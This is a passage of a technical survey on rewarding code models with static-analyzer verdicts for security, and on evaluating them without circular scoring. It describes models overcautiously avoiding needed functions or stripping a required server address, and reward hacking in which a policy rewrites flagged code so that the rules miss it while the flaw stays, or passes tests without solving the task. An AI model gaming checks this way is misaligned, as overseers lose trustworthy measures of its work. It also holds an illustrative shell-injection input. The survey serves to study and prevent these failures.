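If the task requires a safe form that the analyzer flags, as with the `0.0.0.0` address in BaxBench, the result depends on the reward formula. A server that listens only on its own machine gets a clean verdict, but the tests can't reach it:

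| Reward | Required address (flagged, works) | Local address (clean, fails the tests) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean verdict only | 0 | 1 |
| Sum, 0.7 on security | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Sum, equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sum, 0.3 on security | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Gate | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rows, the model learns to write servers that nobody can reach. The gate gives both programs zero, so the model learns nothing from the prompt, not even about an SQL injection elsewhere in the same server.

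A third kind of program could still earn the gate's full reward. It reads the address from an environment variable with `0.0.0.0` as the default, so the server works, and a rule that looks for the address inside the call will probably not match. The policy would then learn to write the address in a form the rule misses. This is harmless for a server that should be public, but it would also hide the address where it is a mistake.

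Saqib and colleagues warn that a model trained for security may refuse to use a function such as `os.popen`, which runs a shell command, even when the task needs it. Among their trained models' errors, they found extra exception handling and wrapper functions in place of simpler calls to libraries that can be misused. On MBXP, a set of simple programming problems, all four of their models had first-attempt success rates 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points lower after LPO than after supervised training alone. These losses are small, and the experiment can't separate the effect of false positives from other effects of preference training.

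### Weaknesses the analyzer never flags

For a blind spot, the gap $J$ is zero, so the formula above reduces to $-(1-\alpha)(f_u - f_s)$, which depends only on the functional reward. The same holds when the analyzer is used as a gate. If it passes secure and insecure programs alike, training favors whichever form passes the tests more often.

The best evidence of what a blind spot can do comes from an experiment in which Yao and colleagues trained on functional tests alone. The share of SafeSQL tasks on which their largest model satisfied the detector fell from 88% to 6%. No one has shown that a blind spot causes such a drop, but the experiment suggests it could, because the detector had no influence on the reward, much as if it had no rule for SQL injection. An analyzer with a real blind spot still reports other weaknesses, though, and what the model learns about those might carry over.

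The drop was also much smaller on SecCodePLT+, which covers many weaknesses. There, training on functional tests alone lowered the share of programs that passed the detector by 22 points for the smallest model but only 4 to 6 points for the other two. SafeSQL consists entirely of database queries, where a safe and an unsafe way to do the same thing are direct alternatives.

Removing the judge's security reward had no such effect in SecCoderX. Without it, Wu and colleagues' model wrote secure programs 48.1% of the time, compared with 47.6% for the untrained model. The rest of the reward favours programs similar to those the untrained model wrote, so it did little to push the model toward new kinds of insecure code. Whether an unrewarded weakness spreads therefore depends on what the other terms reward.

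Functional tests can even penalize the secure version. The `show_invoice` page from the section on choosing an analyzer lets any visitor read any customer's invoice. Suppose a test requests `/invoice/1` without logging in and expects the invoice. The insecure page passes, but a page that checks who is asking refuses the request and fails. No analyzer in the earlier comparison can report the missing check in general, so the combined reward trains the model to leave it out. The remedy in this case is a better test, because the security term does not penalize the missing check.

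### Avoiding a call without removing the flaw

Rules such as Bandit's name particular constructs. Sijwali and Saha list `eval`, unsafe use of `subprocess` and weak cryptography among those that Bandit reports. A reward built on such rules teaches the policy to avoid the constructs, and avoiding them is different from understanding the weakness behind them. Suppose that a web page lets visitors check whether a host is reachable. Here are three ways to run the command:

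```python
subprocess.run("ping -c 1 " + host, shell=True)
subprocess.run(["sh", "-c", "ping -c 1 " + host])
subprocess.run(["ping", "-c", "1", host])
```

If a visitor sends `x; rm -rf uploads`, the first line deletes the upload folder, because the shell treats the semicolon as the start of a new command. The second line starts the same shell explicitly and has the same flaw. The third passes the host as a single argument that no shell interprets.

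Bandit rates the first line as high severity. It also reports the other two, at low severity, because it warns about nearly every use of `subprocess`. With a medium-severity filter, the second and third lines both pass. Without the filter, Bandit flags all three lines, and the repair gets no reward. The reward doesn't separate the second line from the third in either case, so it doesn't favor the repair, and a model that stops writing `shell=True` may still be writing command injections.

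The policy will tend to choose whichever unflagged form it already writes most often. If that form fixes the vulnerability, a crude analyzer rule works well. A trainer can check this by sampling the policy's answers before training and counting how often each unflagged form appears.

### What models did when they read the findings

Lunghi and colleagues directly studied how models respond to findings. In their Steering method, Semgrep checks the program each time the model completes a line. When a rule matches, the software deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the finding and a recommended fix to the prompt, and has the model continue from there. Because this is prompting, the model reads the finding in words and its parameters don't change, whereas a policy in training receives only a number. The results show which findings a model can act on but don't predict what a reward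 would teach it.

On RiskyPy, Steering raised the share of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's programs that were both working and secure from 52.5% to 64.4%. When the model criticized and revised its own code without any analyzer, it reached 63.5% but used about ten times as many tokens as Steering. Steering also lowered the share of programs that worked from 96.3% to 82.2%, so part of the security gain came with a loss of function. Neither Qwen model improved significantly on any of the three benchmarks.

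Lunghi and colleagues also recorded what happened each time a rule interrupted a model. *Solved* means that the finding disappeared and the program works and is secure. *Broke* means that a program that worked without Steering no longer works. *Silenced* means that the finding disappeared and the program works but is still insecure. The table shows these counts in that order, for the six rules that interrupted some model at least ten times:

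| Rule and usual fix | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe XML parser: import a safer one | 30 / 2 / 10 of 99 | 9 / 6 / 17 of 99 | 0 / 2 / 7 of 33 |
| `eval`: rewrite how the program evaluates expressions | 21 / 0 / 6 of 33 | 2 / 23 / 1 of 63 | 0 / 6 / 1 of 19 |
| `pickle`: change the storage format | 7 / 2 / 3 of 12 | 3 / 6 / 2 of 14 | 1 / 4 / 0 of 6 |
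| `shell=True`: turn the command into a list | 4 / 5 / 3 of 45 | 1 / 3 / 0 of 48 | 0 / 5 / 1 of 18 |
| Request to an address chosen at runtime: often none, because the task asks for it | 2 / 5 / 4 of 73 | never interrupted | never interrupted |
| Server on `0.0.0.0`: none, because BaxBench requires it | 0 / 18 / 0 of 78 | 0 / 13 / 0 of 82 | 0 / 7 / 0 of 27 |

Most of the remaining cases are labeled *did nothing*, which covers programs that still trigger the rule and programs that were already secure without Steering. The same tasks recur across runs, so the counts are less independent than they look.

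Models did best on rules that need only a local fix. To satisfy the XML rule, a model can replace Python's standard parser with its `defusedxml` counterpart and leave most of the program alone. This is the only rule on which more than one model solved more programs than it broke. Removing `eval` from a calculator means writing code that parses and evaluates expressions. DeepSeek usually managed this, but Qwen2.5-72B broke 23 programs and solved two. Model size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model did little better than the 14-billion-parameter one. A rule's severity rating didn't predict the outcome either.

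The difference between rules probably matters in training too, because a policy can only learn from repairs it sometimes writes. If 2 of 63 attempts succeed, a group of eight rollouts has a 23% chance of containing a successful one. At DeepSeek's rate of 21 in 33, nearly every group would contain one. The real chances are probably lower, because attempts made after reading a finding are likely to succeed more often than unaided rollouts. For a rule that requires restructuring, the trainer may need to show the model some finished repairs before reinforcement learning starts.

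The server rule produced what Lunghi and colleagues call *overcompliance*. They instructed the models to follow a recommendation only if it didn't conflict with the task. But the models removed the required address in 79 of the 83 cases where the rule matched and the program had worked without Steering, and two of the three models removed it every time. The rate of successful attacks on DeepSeek's BaxBench programs then fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, partly because the exploits couldn't reach the servers either. Human programmers usually ignore such a false alarm, so their code still works.

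The models didn't always follow the analyzer's rules. When a rule flagged requests to addresses chosen at runtime, DeepSeek kept the requests in 53.4% of cases, and many of those tasks required them.

The *broke* counts understate the damage because Lunghi and colleagues check the labels in a fixed order, and a program that was secure without Steering gets *did nothing* even if Steering broke it. They describe the counts as upper bounds, since one broken program counts against every rule that interrupted it. But on BaxBench alone, DeepSeek went from about 166 working programs to about 121, a net loss of about 45. Only 32 of its cases on all three benchmarks are labeled *broke*.

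The silenced programs are the most worrying for a reward. Across all models and rules, the finding disappeared in 137 cases where the program was working but insecure beforehand and still worked afterwards. The program became secure in 80 of these cases and stayed insecure in 57, but a gate would give all 137 the full reward. Some of the 57 programs may have kept an unrelated weakness that the rule was never meant to report, so the label doesn't show that a model hid the flaw.

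### Weaknesses missing from the training data

If training teaches general caution, it should also reduce weaknesses that the training data doesn't cover. Few studies test this. *SecPI* (2026), which trains reasoning models to think about security without being told to, states that no earlier method of this kind had generalized strongly from one group of CWEs to another. It adds that the test is hard to design because CWEs overlap, so a training set without path traversal may still contain examples of a closely related weakness. In SecPI's own experiment, training on one group of CWEs substantially improved results on another, in both directions. Generating the training examples with prompts that named the CWE gave much worse results than using prompts that asked for security in general.

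Saqib and colleagues ran a similar test on StarCoder2. They listed every CWE in two benchmarks, removed the matching pairs from DiSCo, and trained with LPO on the rest:

| Training | Insecure on SecurityEval | Insecure on LLMSecEval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 56.3% | 65.8% |
| LPO, benchmark CWEs removed | 16.6% | 18.5% |
| LPO, full dataset | 11.4% | 12.6% |

Most of the gain remained without the training examples for the tested weaknesses. The paper attributes this to the connections between CWEs and the breadth of DiSCo, which still covers hundreds of others. However, CodeQL and Bandit scored both benchmarks, so the test covers only weaknesses that these two analyzers can report. It shows that a model can improve on a weakness missing from its training pairs, but not whether it can improve on one that the analyzers can't report, which is the harder question for an analyzer-based reward.

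*SecureVibe* (2026) comes closer to answering it because it tests on BaxBench, which uses working exploits to decide whether a program is insecure. Three CWEs in BaxBench, accounting for 140 test cases, were missing from the training data: CWE-117 (unsafe log entries), CWE-400 (uncontrolled use of resources) and CWE-434 (unrestricted file uploads). CodeQL's Python coverage list has no query for CWE-434. Gains carried over to these three CWEs and to 48 other unseen CWEs in SusVibes, a benchmark of feature requests for whole repositories. The version trained with reinforcement learning did better on BaxBench, and one trained by distillation with hints did better on SusVibes. But *SecureVibe* counts a CWE as unseen if its exact number is missing, so the training data may include closely related CWEs.

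*DeepGuard* (2026) reports that its models kept a high share of secure code on 12 test scenarios for four CWEs left out of training, while the share fell more with SVEN, an older method, on some models. Twelve scenarios are too few to show how far the result extends.

Security training can also make a model's code less secure. *Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026) trained models on C and C++ code covering 110 CWEs and tested them on the 40 in CodeQL's standard benchmark. CodeLlama-7B produced 30 vulnerabilities before this training and 58 after ordinary supervised training (another passage in the paper gives 50), an increase the paper attributes to memorized fixes. With the paper's own method, which makes the model learn from its mistakes, the count was 27. The training and test CWEs probably overlap, so these results are weak evidence about weaknesses not covered in training.

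None of these studies sorts its results by whether an analyzer had a rule for the weakness. A direct test would train one policy with an analyzer's verdicts and another without them, then use exploits to count the weaknesses in each policy's code that the analyzer has no rule for. If the first policy wrote fewer of them, it would have learned something beyond the analyzer's rules.

### Remedies and what they cost

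The easiest remedy is to drop rules that conflict with the task. Lunghi and colleagues recommend removing such findings before a model receives them, since telling the model to ignore them didn't work. In training, a conflict shows up as a prompt where many rollouts pass the functional tests and all of those have the same finding. A person then has to decide whether the task requires the flagged pattern or the policy always makes the same mistake. If a known secure solution exists, running the analyzer on it usually gives the answer.

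Dropping a rule only for the prompts where it flags acceptable code is better than dropping it everywhere. Binding to `0.0.0.0` is right for a public web server but wrong for a tool that should only answer requests from its own machine. A list of excluded rules for each prompt still lets the reward penalize the second case, but somebody has to maintain the list.

Lunghi and colleagues also suggest letting the model contest a finding, so that it either fixes the flagged code or explains why the specification requires that code. In a training loop, a judge would have to grade these explanations, and the model could earn reward for a false explanation that convinces the judge.

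Another remedy is to base the reward only on rules that pass an error audit. Auditing six rules with 400 labelled programs each takes 200 hours at five minutes per program. Checking 50 flagged programs per rule measures only precision, to within about 14 percentage points, but that is enough to reject a rule whose flags are nearly always wrong. The trainer also has to repeat the audit during the run, because the code the policy writes changes.

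Dropping a rule from the reward creates a blind spot for the weakness it detected, leaving only the functional reward to influence whether the model writes the insecure form. A noisy rule whose gap is clearly positive can be better than none if the gap outweighs any functional advantage of the insecure form. Dropped rules should still run on a sample of rollouts so that the trainer can notice a sudden rise in their findings.

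Blind spots need a different kind of check, and tests can supply it. For the invoice page, the missing test logs in as one customer and asks for another's invoice:

```python
def test_other_customer_is_refused(client):
    log_in(client, "alice")
    response = client.get("/invoice/7")    # belongs to Bob
    assert response.status_code in (403, 404)
```

A second test has to check that Alice can read her own invoice, or the policy could pass by refusing everyone. The prompt must also explain how users log in, and each task needs its own database with at least two customers. At 20 minutes per task, 500 tasks would take about 167 hours. The trainer doesn't need these tests for every prompt, because GRPO compares rollouts only within a prompt. A few hundred prompts that target the analyzer's most important blind spots can be mixed with thousands that rely on the analyzer.

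Tests can also accept wrong fixes. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined tests for ordinary bug fixes. Of 873 attempts in the data used to train one coding agent, 19.4% passed their tests with a change that behaves differently from the real fix on a case described in the bug report. A model given one attempt per task to pass the tests without solving the task succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2 but only 2 of 62 from Terminal-Bench 4.1. Security tests may be easier or harder to exploit, and the policy would have many more attempts.

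Auditing the tests is cheap. The main execution checks and the two checks of training data cost about $87 in model calls, plus a few hours of computing in containers. An audit of a security test can reuse the pairs of vulnerable and repaired programs from the coverage check done before training. The test must fail on the vulnerable program and pass on the repaired one. Having a model try to write an insecure program that passes the test would also catch tests that block only one form of the attack.

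## Testing the trained model with independent checks

Scoring a trained model with the analyzer that supplied its reward is a *circular evaluation*. Training pushes the model toward programs that this analyzer passes, so the score should rise whether or not the programs become more secure. Yao and colleagues, for example, evaluated security with REAL's own detector.

The score is the share of programs that the analyzer doesn't flag. If $\pi$ is the share of insecure programs, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false-positive rate, then the flagged share is

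$$q = \pi R + (1-\pi)F$$

The trainer wants $q$ to fall because $\pi$ has fallen. But $q$ also falls if $R$ falls because the insecure programs now take forms that the rules miss, or if $F$ falls because the model has stopped writing safe code that the analyzer wrongly flags.

In the earlier user-lookup example, training against Bandit's filter cut the share of flagged programs from 30% to zero, but the share of injectable programs fell only from 50% to 29%, because the filter misses SQL strings built on an earlier line. If the policy instead moves every flagged string up a line, the flagged share still falls to zero, but half of the programs remain injectable.

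### Twelve gains by the analyzers, two by the oracle

To measure how far the two kinds of score can diverge, Lunghi and colleagues scored the same programs both ways. Both scores require a program to work. The first also requires that neither Semgrep nor Bandit flags it, and the second that the benchmark's security oracle classifies it as secure.

They applied both measures to four ways of showing a model the analyzer's findings. Steering, described earlier, adds the finding to the prompt during generation, and Comment writes it into the code as a comment. FDSP, an older method, has the model repair a finished program until the analyzer reports nothing. They ran it once with Bandit and once with Semgrep. The table shows the change on RiskyPy, in percentage points, compared with the same model without guidance:

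| Method | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B: analyzers | Oracle | Qwen2.5-72B: analyzers | Oracle | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash: analyzers | Oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FDSP with Bandit | +27.4 | −4.1 | +27.9 | −4.1 | +43.8 | +13.7 |
| FDSP with Semgrep | +28.8 | −4.1 | +29.7 | −4.6 | +48.4 | +9.1 |
| Comment | +24.7 | 0.0 | +28.8 | +0.5 | +12.3 | −6.8 |
| Steering | +21.9 | −2.7 | +25.1 | −4.1 | +47.0 | +11.9 |

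All 12 gains are statistically significant by the analyzers' measure, but only two are significant by the oracle's measure, those for Steering and for FDSP with Bandit, both with DeepSeek. In seven of the 12 comparisons, the share of programs that both worked and were secure fell.

The oracle here, GPT-5.1, is far from perfect, but its mistakes can't explain the difference. If they shrank every change to 70% of its true size, a real gain of 30 points would appear as a gain of 21, not a loss of 4.6.

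Circular scores can also distort comparisons between methods. By the analyzers' measure, Steering improved DeepSeek's score by 47.0 points, almost three times the 16.4 points from Self-Refine, in which the model criticizes its own code without an analyzer. By the oracle's measure, Steering gained 11.9 points and Self-Refine 11.0.

These results come from prompting, so the divergence may differ in size after training with a reward. The cause is the same, though, because prompting and reward training both steer the programs toward a clean verdict.

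### Why a second analyzer helps less than it seems

One possible remedy is to train with one analyzer and test with another. The results for FDSP with Bandit provide a direct test of this idea, because Semgrep played no part in the repairs. With Qwen2.5-72B, the share of programs that worked and passed Semgrep rose from 19.2% to 47.0%, but the share that worked and satisfied the oracle fell from 34.7% to 30.6%.

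Lunghi and colleagues explain that Bandit and Semgrep share rules for the patterns that dominate their benchmarks: `eval`, `pickle`, `subprocess` with `shell=True`, and the standard XML parsers. A program that passes one tool by avoiding such a call usually passes the other too.

A second analyzer is a better check if it works differently from the one used in training. CodeQL would still find the SQL string that the model moved up a line, provided that the value came from a source defined in its queries. But even if several analyzers agree, the code may still have a weakness that none of them can report, such as a missing authorization check.

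### Tests, people and language models as judges

Tests that run the program do not depend on what the code looks like. Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) introduced *CWEval*, a benchmark that checks both function and security on the same task. They found that models write a notable amount of code that works but is insecure, and that earlier evaluations were seriously inaccurate.

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) compares models using CWEval, which it describes as 119 tasks covering 31 CWEs in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. Each task has a functional test suite and a security test that runs the program on an input designed to trigger the weakness. A program fails the security test only if it behaves insecurely on that input. A program with the injection that Bandit's filter missed would fail such a test wherever the model put the string.

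The tests have limited coverage, with 119 tasks for 31 CWEs, or fewer than four per CWE on average. A program that resists the one attack in a test may still be vulnerable to another. The tests can also contain mistakes, and *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* made three minor fixes to them. It calls code that passes the functional tests "functionally plausible", because passing a test suite doesn't prove that a program is correct.

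SecCodePLT, another test-based benchmark, covers about 27 CWEs, judging by Liu and colleagues' comparison. Yao and colleagues trained REAL on tasks from an extended version of SecCodePLT, so a model trained that way needs to be tested on a different benchmark, or at least on tasks it hasn't seen.

BaxBench's live exploits come closest to a real attack, but its attack rate is misleading on its own, since nobody can exploit a server that doesn't start. When Lunghi and colleagues ran FDSP with Bandit on DeepSeek's BaxBench programs, successful attacks fell from 32.1% of the programs to none, but the share of working servers also fell, from 65.9% to 2.4%.

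Human reviewers can recognize a weakness that nobody wrote a test for, such as the invoice page that any visitor can read. But they are slow, and they need a precise definition of "insecure". The two engineers who labelled RiskyPy programs disagreed on a third of them.

Language-model judges are cheaper, but their quality varies a lot. Wu and colleagues tested two commercial models on four sets of labelled programs and told them which CWE to look for. Assuming half of the programs are vulnerable, the average reward gap was about 0.24 for GPT-4.1 and about 0.05 for Gemini-2.5-Flash, which classified most programs as vulnerable whether they were or not.

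They also used Gemini-2.5-Flash to rate how well programs work when a benchmark has no unit tests. They checked 50 of its ratings by hand and considered the vast majority correct. They argue that its ranking of models agrees with the ranking by unit tests on CWEval.

In their appendix, Gemini-2.5-Flash rated its own programs at 95.1%, the highest score among five models, but it got 35.3% on CWEval's unit tests, the lowest of the five. Part of the gap may come from different tasks or from answers in a format that the tests couldn't read, but a model still should not judge its own code.

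### ProSec on two benchmarks

Wu and colleagues compared SecCoderX with earlier methods and found a reversal in the results. One earlier method, ProSec, trains on preference pairs sampled from the model itself. They tested ProSec on two benchmarks. Meta's CyberSecEval includes secure-coding tasks that it scores with a rule-based checker, while CWEval runs the code. In the table, "secure" is the share of programs that pass the security check, and "functional" is the average functional score, which comes from unit tests on CWEval and from Gemini's ratings on CyberSecEval.

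| Model | CyberSecEval: secure | Functional | CWEval: secure | Functional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeLlama-7B, untrained | 64.5% | 36.3% | 23.5% | 42.5% |
| with ProSec | 77.0% | 13.9% | 16.0% | 27.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, untrained | 62.4% | 45.6% | 32.8% | 59.1% |
| with ProSec | 71.7% | 22.7% | 14.6% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, untrained | 61.5% | 54.3% | 33.6% | 60.2% |
| with ProSec | 69.3% | 25.7% | 27.4% | 48.6% |

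Compared with no security training, the two earlier methods, ProSec and SafeCoder, both raised the security scores of all three models on the benchmark that matches rules and lowered them on the benchmark that runs the code.

The functional scores suggest that broken programs could explain this result, so it isn't proof that ProSec teaches models to hide flaws from rules. A program that crashes can't pass a CWEval security test, but it can easily pass a checker that looks for dangerous patterns. If training breaks many programs, the CWEval score falls and the checker score may rise, even if nothing has changed in the programs that still work.

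The paper's combined measure makes it possible to test this. The *effective safety rate* averages each program's functional score $f_i$, counting it as zero if the program is insecure:

$$\text{ESR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i f_i \, s_i$$

where $s_i$ is 1 for a secure program and 0 otherwise. Dividing the ESR by the average functional score gives the share of all functional credit that belongs to secure programs. Broken programs earn little or no credit, so they hardly affect this share. From the published figures it comes to:

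| Model | CyberSecEval: untrained | With ProSec | CWEval: untrained | With ProSec |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeLlama-7B | 58% | 69% | 45% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 58% | 63% | 51% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 59% | 63% | 55% | 51% |

By this calculation, lost functionality explains most of ProSec's fall on CWEval. Its working programs were about as secure as those of the untrained models, slightly more secure for one model and slightly less for two. But running the code gives no clear sign that the working programs became safer, so it doesn't confirm the gains on CyberSecEval. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, SafeCoder's working programs seem to have become less secure, since the share that were secure on CWEval fell from 55% to 39%.

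The results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B need particular caution because Wu and colleagues reproduced the ProSec version themselves. ProSec's developers had released neither a trained version of this model nor the settings for it, so the team trained one on ProSec data prepared for CodeLlama-7B, although ProSec is meant to train a model on its own mistakes. The reproduction can't fully explain the fall, since the paper marks only the 7-billion-parameter model as reproduced and the 3-billion-parameter model fell much further.

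Liu and colleagues got a different result with ProSec on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, after one of ProSec's developers helped them set it up. The security score rose from 64.9% to 75.5% on CyberSecEval, which they scored with CodeGuru, and from 48.0% to 56.0% on CWEval's Python tasks. The share of problems solved on HumanEval+, a general coding benchmark, rose from 79.9% to 82.3%, whereas it fell from 79.9% to 59.5% in the reproduction by Wu and colleagues. The reversal didn't occur in Liu and colleagues' run, where the model kept its coding ability.

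Some of these differences may also be due to chance. The drop from 33.6% to 27.4% is about eight tasks, and the 95% margin of error on such a difference is roughly ±12 points. Of ProSec's three drops on CWEval, only the 18-point drop with the 3-billion-parameter model clearly exceeds this margin. SecCoderX's gain with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, from 33.6% to 38.7%, is six tasks and also within the margin.

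Some programs also appear to be missing from the count, because no whole number of passes out of 119 tasks gives 14.6%, but 15 out of 103 does. If the 16 missing programs were failures, the true score would be 15 out of 119, or 12.6%.

The two benchmarks differ in their tasks as well as their checkers, and some weaknesses may be harder to avoid in CWEval's tasks. Running both checkers on the same programs would settle this. The RiskyPy result comes from such a comparison, so it is better evidence of circularity than ProSec's two scores.

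### PurpCode's results sorted by judge

PurpCode's reward came from CodeGuru, so its results mean most when sorted by who judged them. Liu and colleagues give the percentages below for the 14-billion-parameter version, at the start, after the supervised stage that teaches security rules, and after reinforcement learning:

| Benchmark | Judge | Start | After rules | After RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
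| CyberSecEval, secure code | CodeGuru | 64.9 | 68.2 | 76.6 |
| Attack prompts from rival university teams | CodeGuru | 47.9 | 59.1 | 79.3 |
| XSCode, harmless requests answered with secure code | CodeGuru and a refusal judge | 83.9 | 84.7 | 97.3 |
| CodeLMSec | CodeQL | 39.6 | 54.7 | 98.4 |
| CWEval, Python tasks | tests, plus CodeQL by their account | 48.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 |

CodeGuru, the analyzer used in training, also judged three of PurpCode's five evaluations. For CyberSecEval, the team replaced the benchmark's own checker with CodeGuru because pattern matching can be inaccurate. CodeGuru may well be more accurate, but using it made the check circular. Wu and colleagues tested PurpCode-14B on five languages with the benchmark's original checker and measured 76.5%, so the high score doesn't depend on CodeGuru alone. However, both checkers look for known patterns.

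The largest gain is on CodeLMSec, which uses a different analyzer as its judge, but a model with a near-perfect CodeLMSec score can still be badly damaged. SafeCoder, with the same starting model, scored 97.9% on CodeLMSec, while its CWEval score fell from 48.0% to 20.0% and its HumanEval+ score from 79.9% to 48.8%. SafeCoder also answered only 15% of the requests on one test of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

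PurpCode solved 82.4% of HumanEval+ and refused fewer harmless requests than the model it started from. These results rule out broken code and refusals as the main source of its gains, but the model could still be writing code that avoids the analyzer's rules and keeps the flaw.

CWEval, the only benchmark that runs the code, shows the smallest gain, four points. All its Python scores are multiples of four, which fits a set of 25 tasks, so the gain is probably a single task. The rule-learning stage produced the whole gain, and reinforcement learning added nothing. With so few tasks, a true gain of either ten points or zero could easily produce this result.

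PurpCode's main comparison with other models has the same weakness. CodeGuru scored the CyberSecEval and attack-prompt results, and only PurpCode had been trained to pass its checks. The 32-billion-parameter version produced secure code on 80.8% of CyberSecEval's tasks and 94.8% of CodeLMSec's. The best scores among five other models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, were 72.3% and 78.1%. On the attack prompts, PurpCode scored 77.6% and Sonnet 4 scored 57.3%, although the rival teams had designed those prompts against a smaller PurpCode model. The main comparison leaves out CWEval.

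Wu and colleagues ran CWEval on PurpCode-14B in all the benchmark's languages. The model scored 34.5% on security, compared with 44.9% for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. PurpCode started from a general Qwen2.5 model instead of the coding one, and its training covered only Python, so the lower score is not evidence that the training did harm.

### A testing protocol

The comparisons above suggest a protocol for testing a model trained on an analyzer's verdicts. The trainer should settle the protocol before training and not use its tests to choose settings or decide when to stop, because each such choice fits the model a little more closely to the tests.

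1. *Require function and security on the same task.* The main result is the share of tasks on which one program passes both the functional and the security tests. On BaxBench, this measure fell from 38.9% to 2.4% when FDSP broke DeepSeek's servers, while the attack rate alone suggested perfect security. The training analyzer's score belongs beside it as a diagnostic. If the analyzer's score climbs by 30 points and the combined score stays flat, the model has learned to satisfy the rules.

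2. *Compare with untrained baselines.* The original model should answer the same prompts with the same settings. A second run of it should add an instruction to write secure code, and CWEval supplies its prompts with and without one. If the instruction achieves as much as the training did, there was little reason to train. A third useful baseline is a model trained on functional tests alone, which shows what the verdicts added.

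3. *Pair the results by task.* Lunghi and colleagues used McNemar's test, which looks only at the tasks where the two models' outcomes differ. Suppose that training yields a net gain of eight tasks. If the model gained ten and lost two, chance alone would produce a split this uneven about 4% of the time. If it gained 20 and lost 12, the figure is over 20%, and the same net gain is weak evidence. Repeating the training with another random seed shows how much of a gain comes from the particular run.

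4. *Report results by CWE and hold some weaknesses out.* One total can hide a large gain on injections and a loss elsewhere. The CWEs should fall into three groups, chosen before training:

| Group | Example | What a gain would mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The analyzer has a rule, and the training prompts target the weakness | SQL injection | the model learned what the reward taught |
| The analyzer has a rule, but the trainer left the weakness out of the prompts | unsafe deserialization | the lesson carried over to a new weakness |
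| The analyzer has no rule | missing authorization | the model learned something beyond the rules |

The held-out group should be a whole branch of the CWE tree, not just one CWE number. CWEval has too few tasks per CWE for this breakdown. Each group needs at least 30 tasks, and even then the margin of error on a difference between two models can reach about 25 percentage points without pairing the results by task. The trainer needs to write the tests for the third group, such as the one in which Alice asks for Bob's invoice.

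5. *Read a sample by hand.* Two people should read the same programs without knowing which model wrote them or what the analyzer reported. The most informative programs are those that work and pass the analyzer but fail a security test, because they show which forms the policy has moved to. Programs that passed every check need reading too, since they may contain flaws that no rule or test covers. If the readers find nothing wrong in 60 such programs, up to 5% of all the programs that passed could still be insecure, at 95% confidence.
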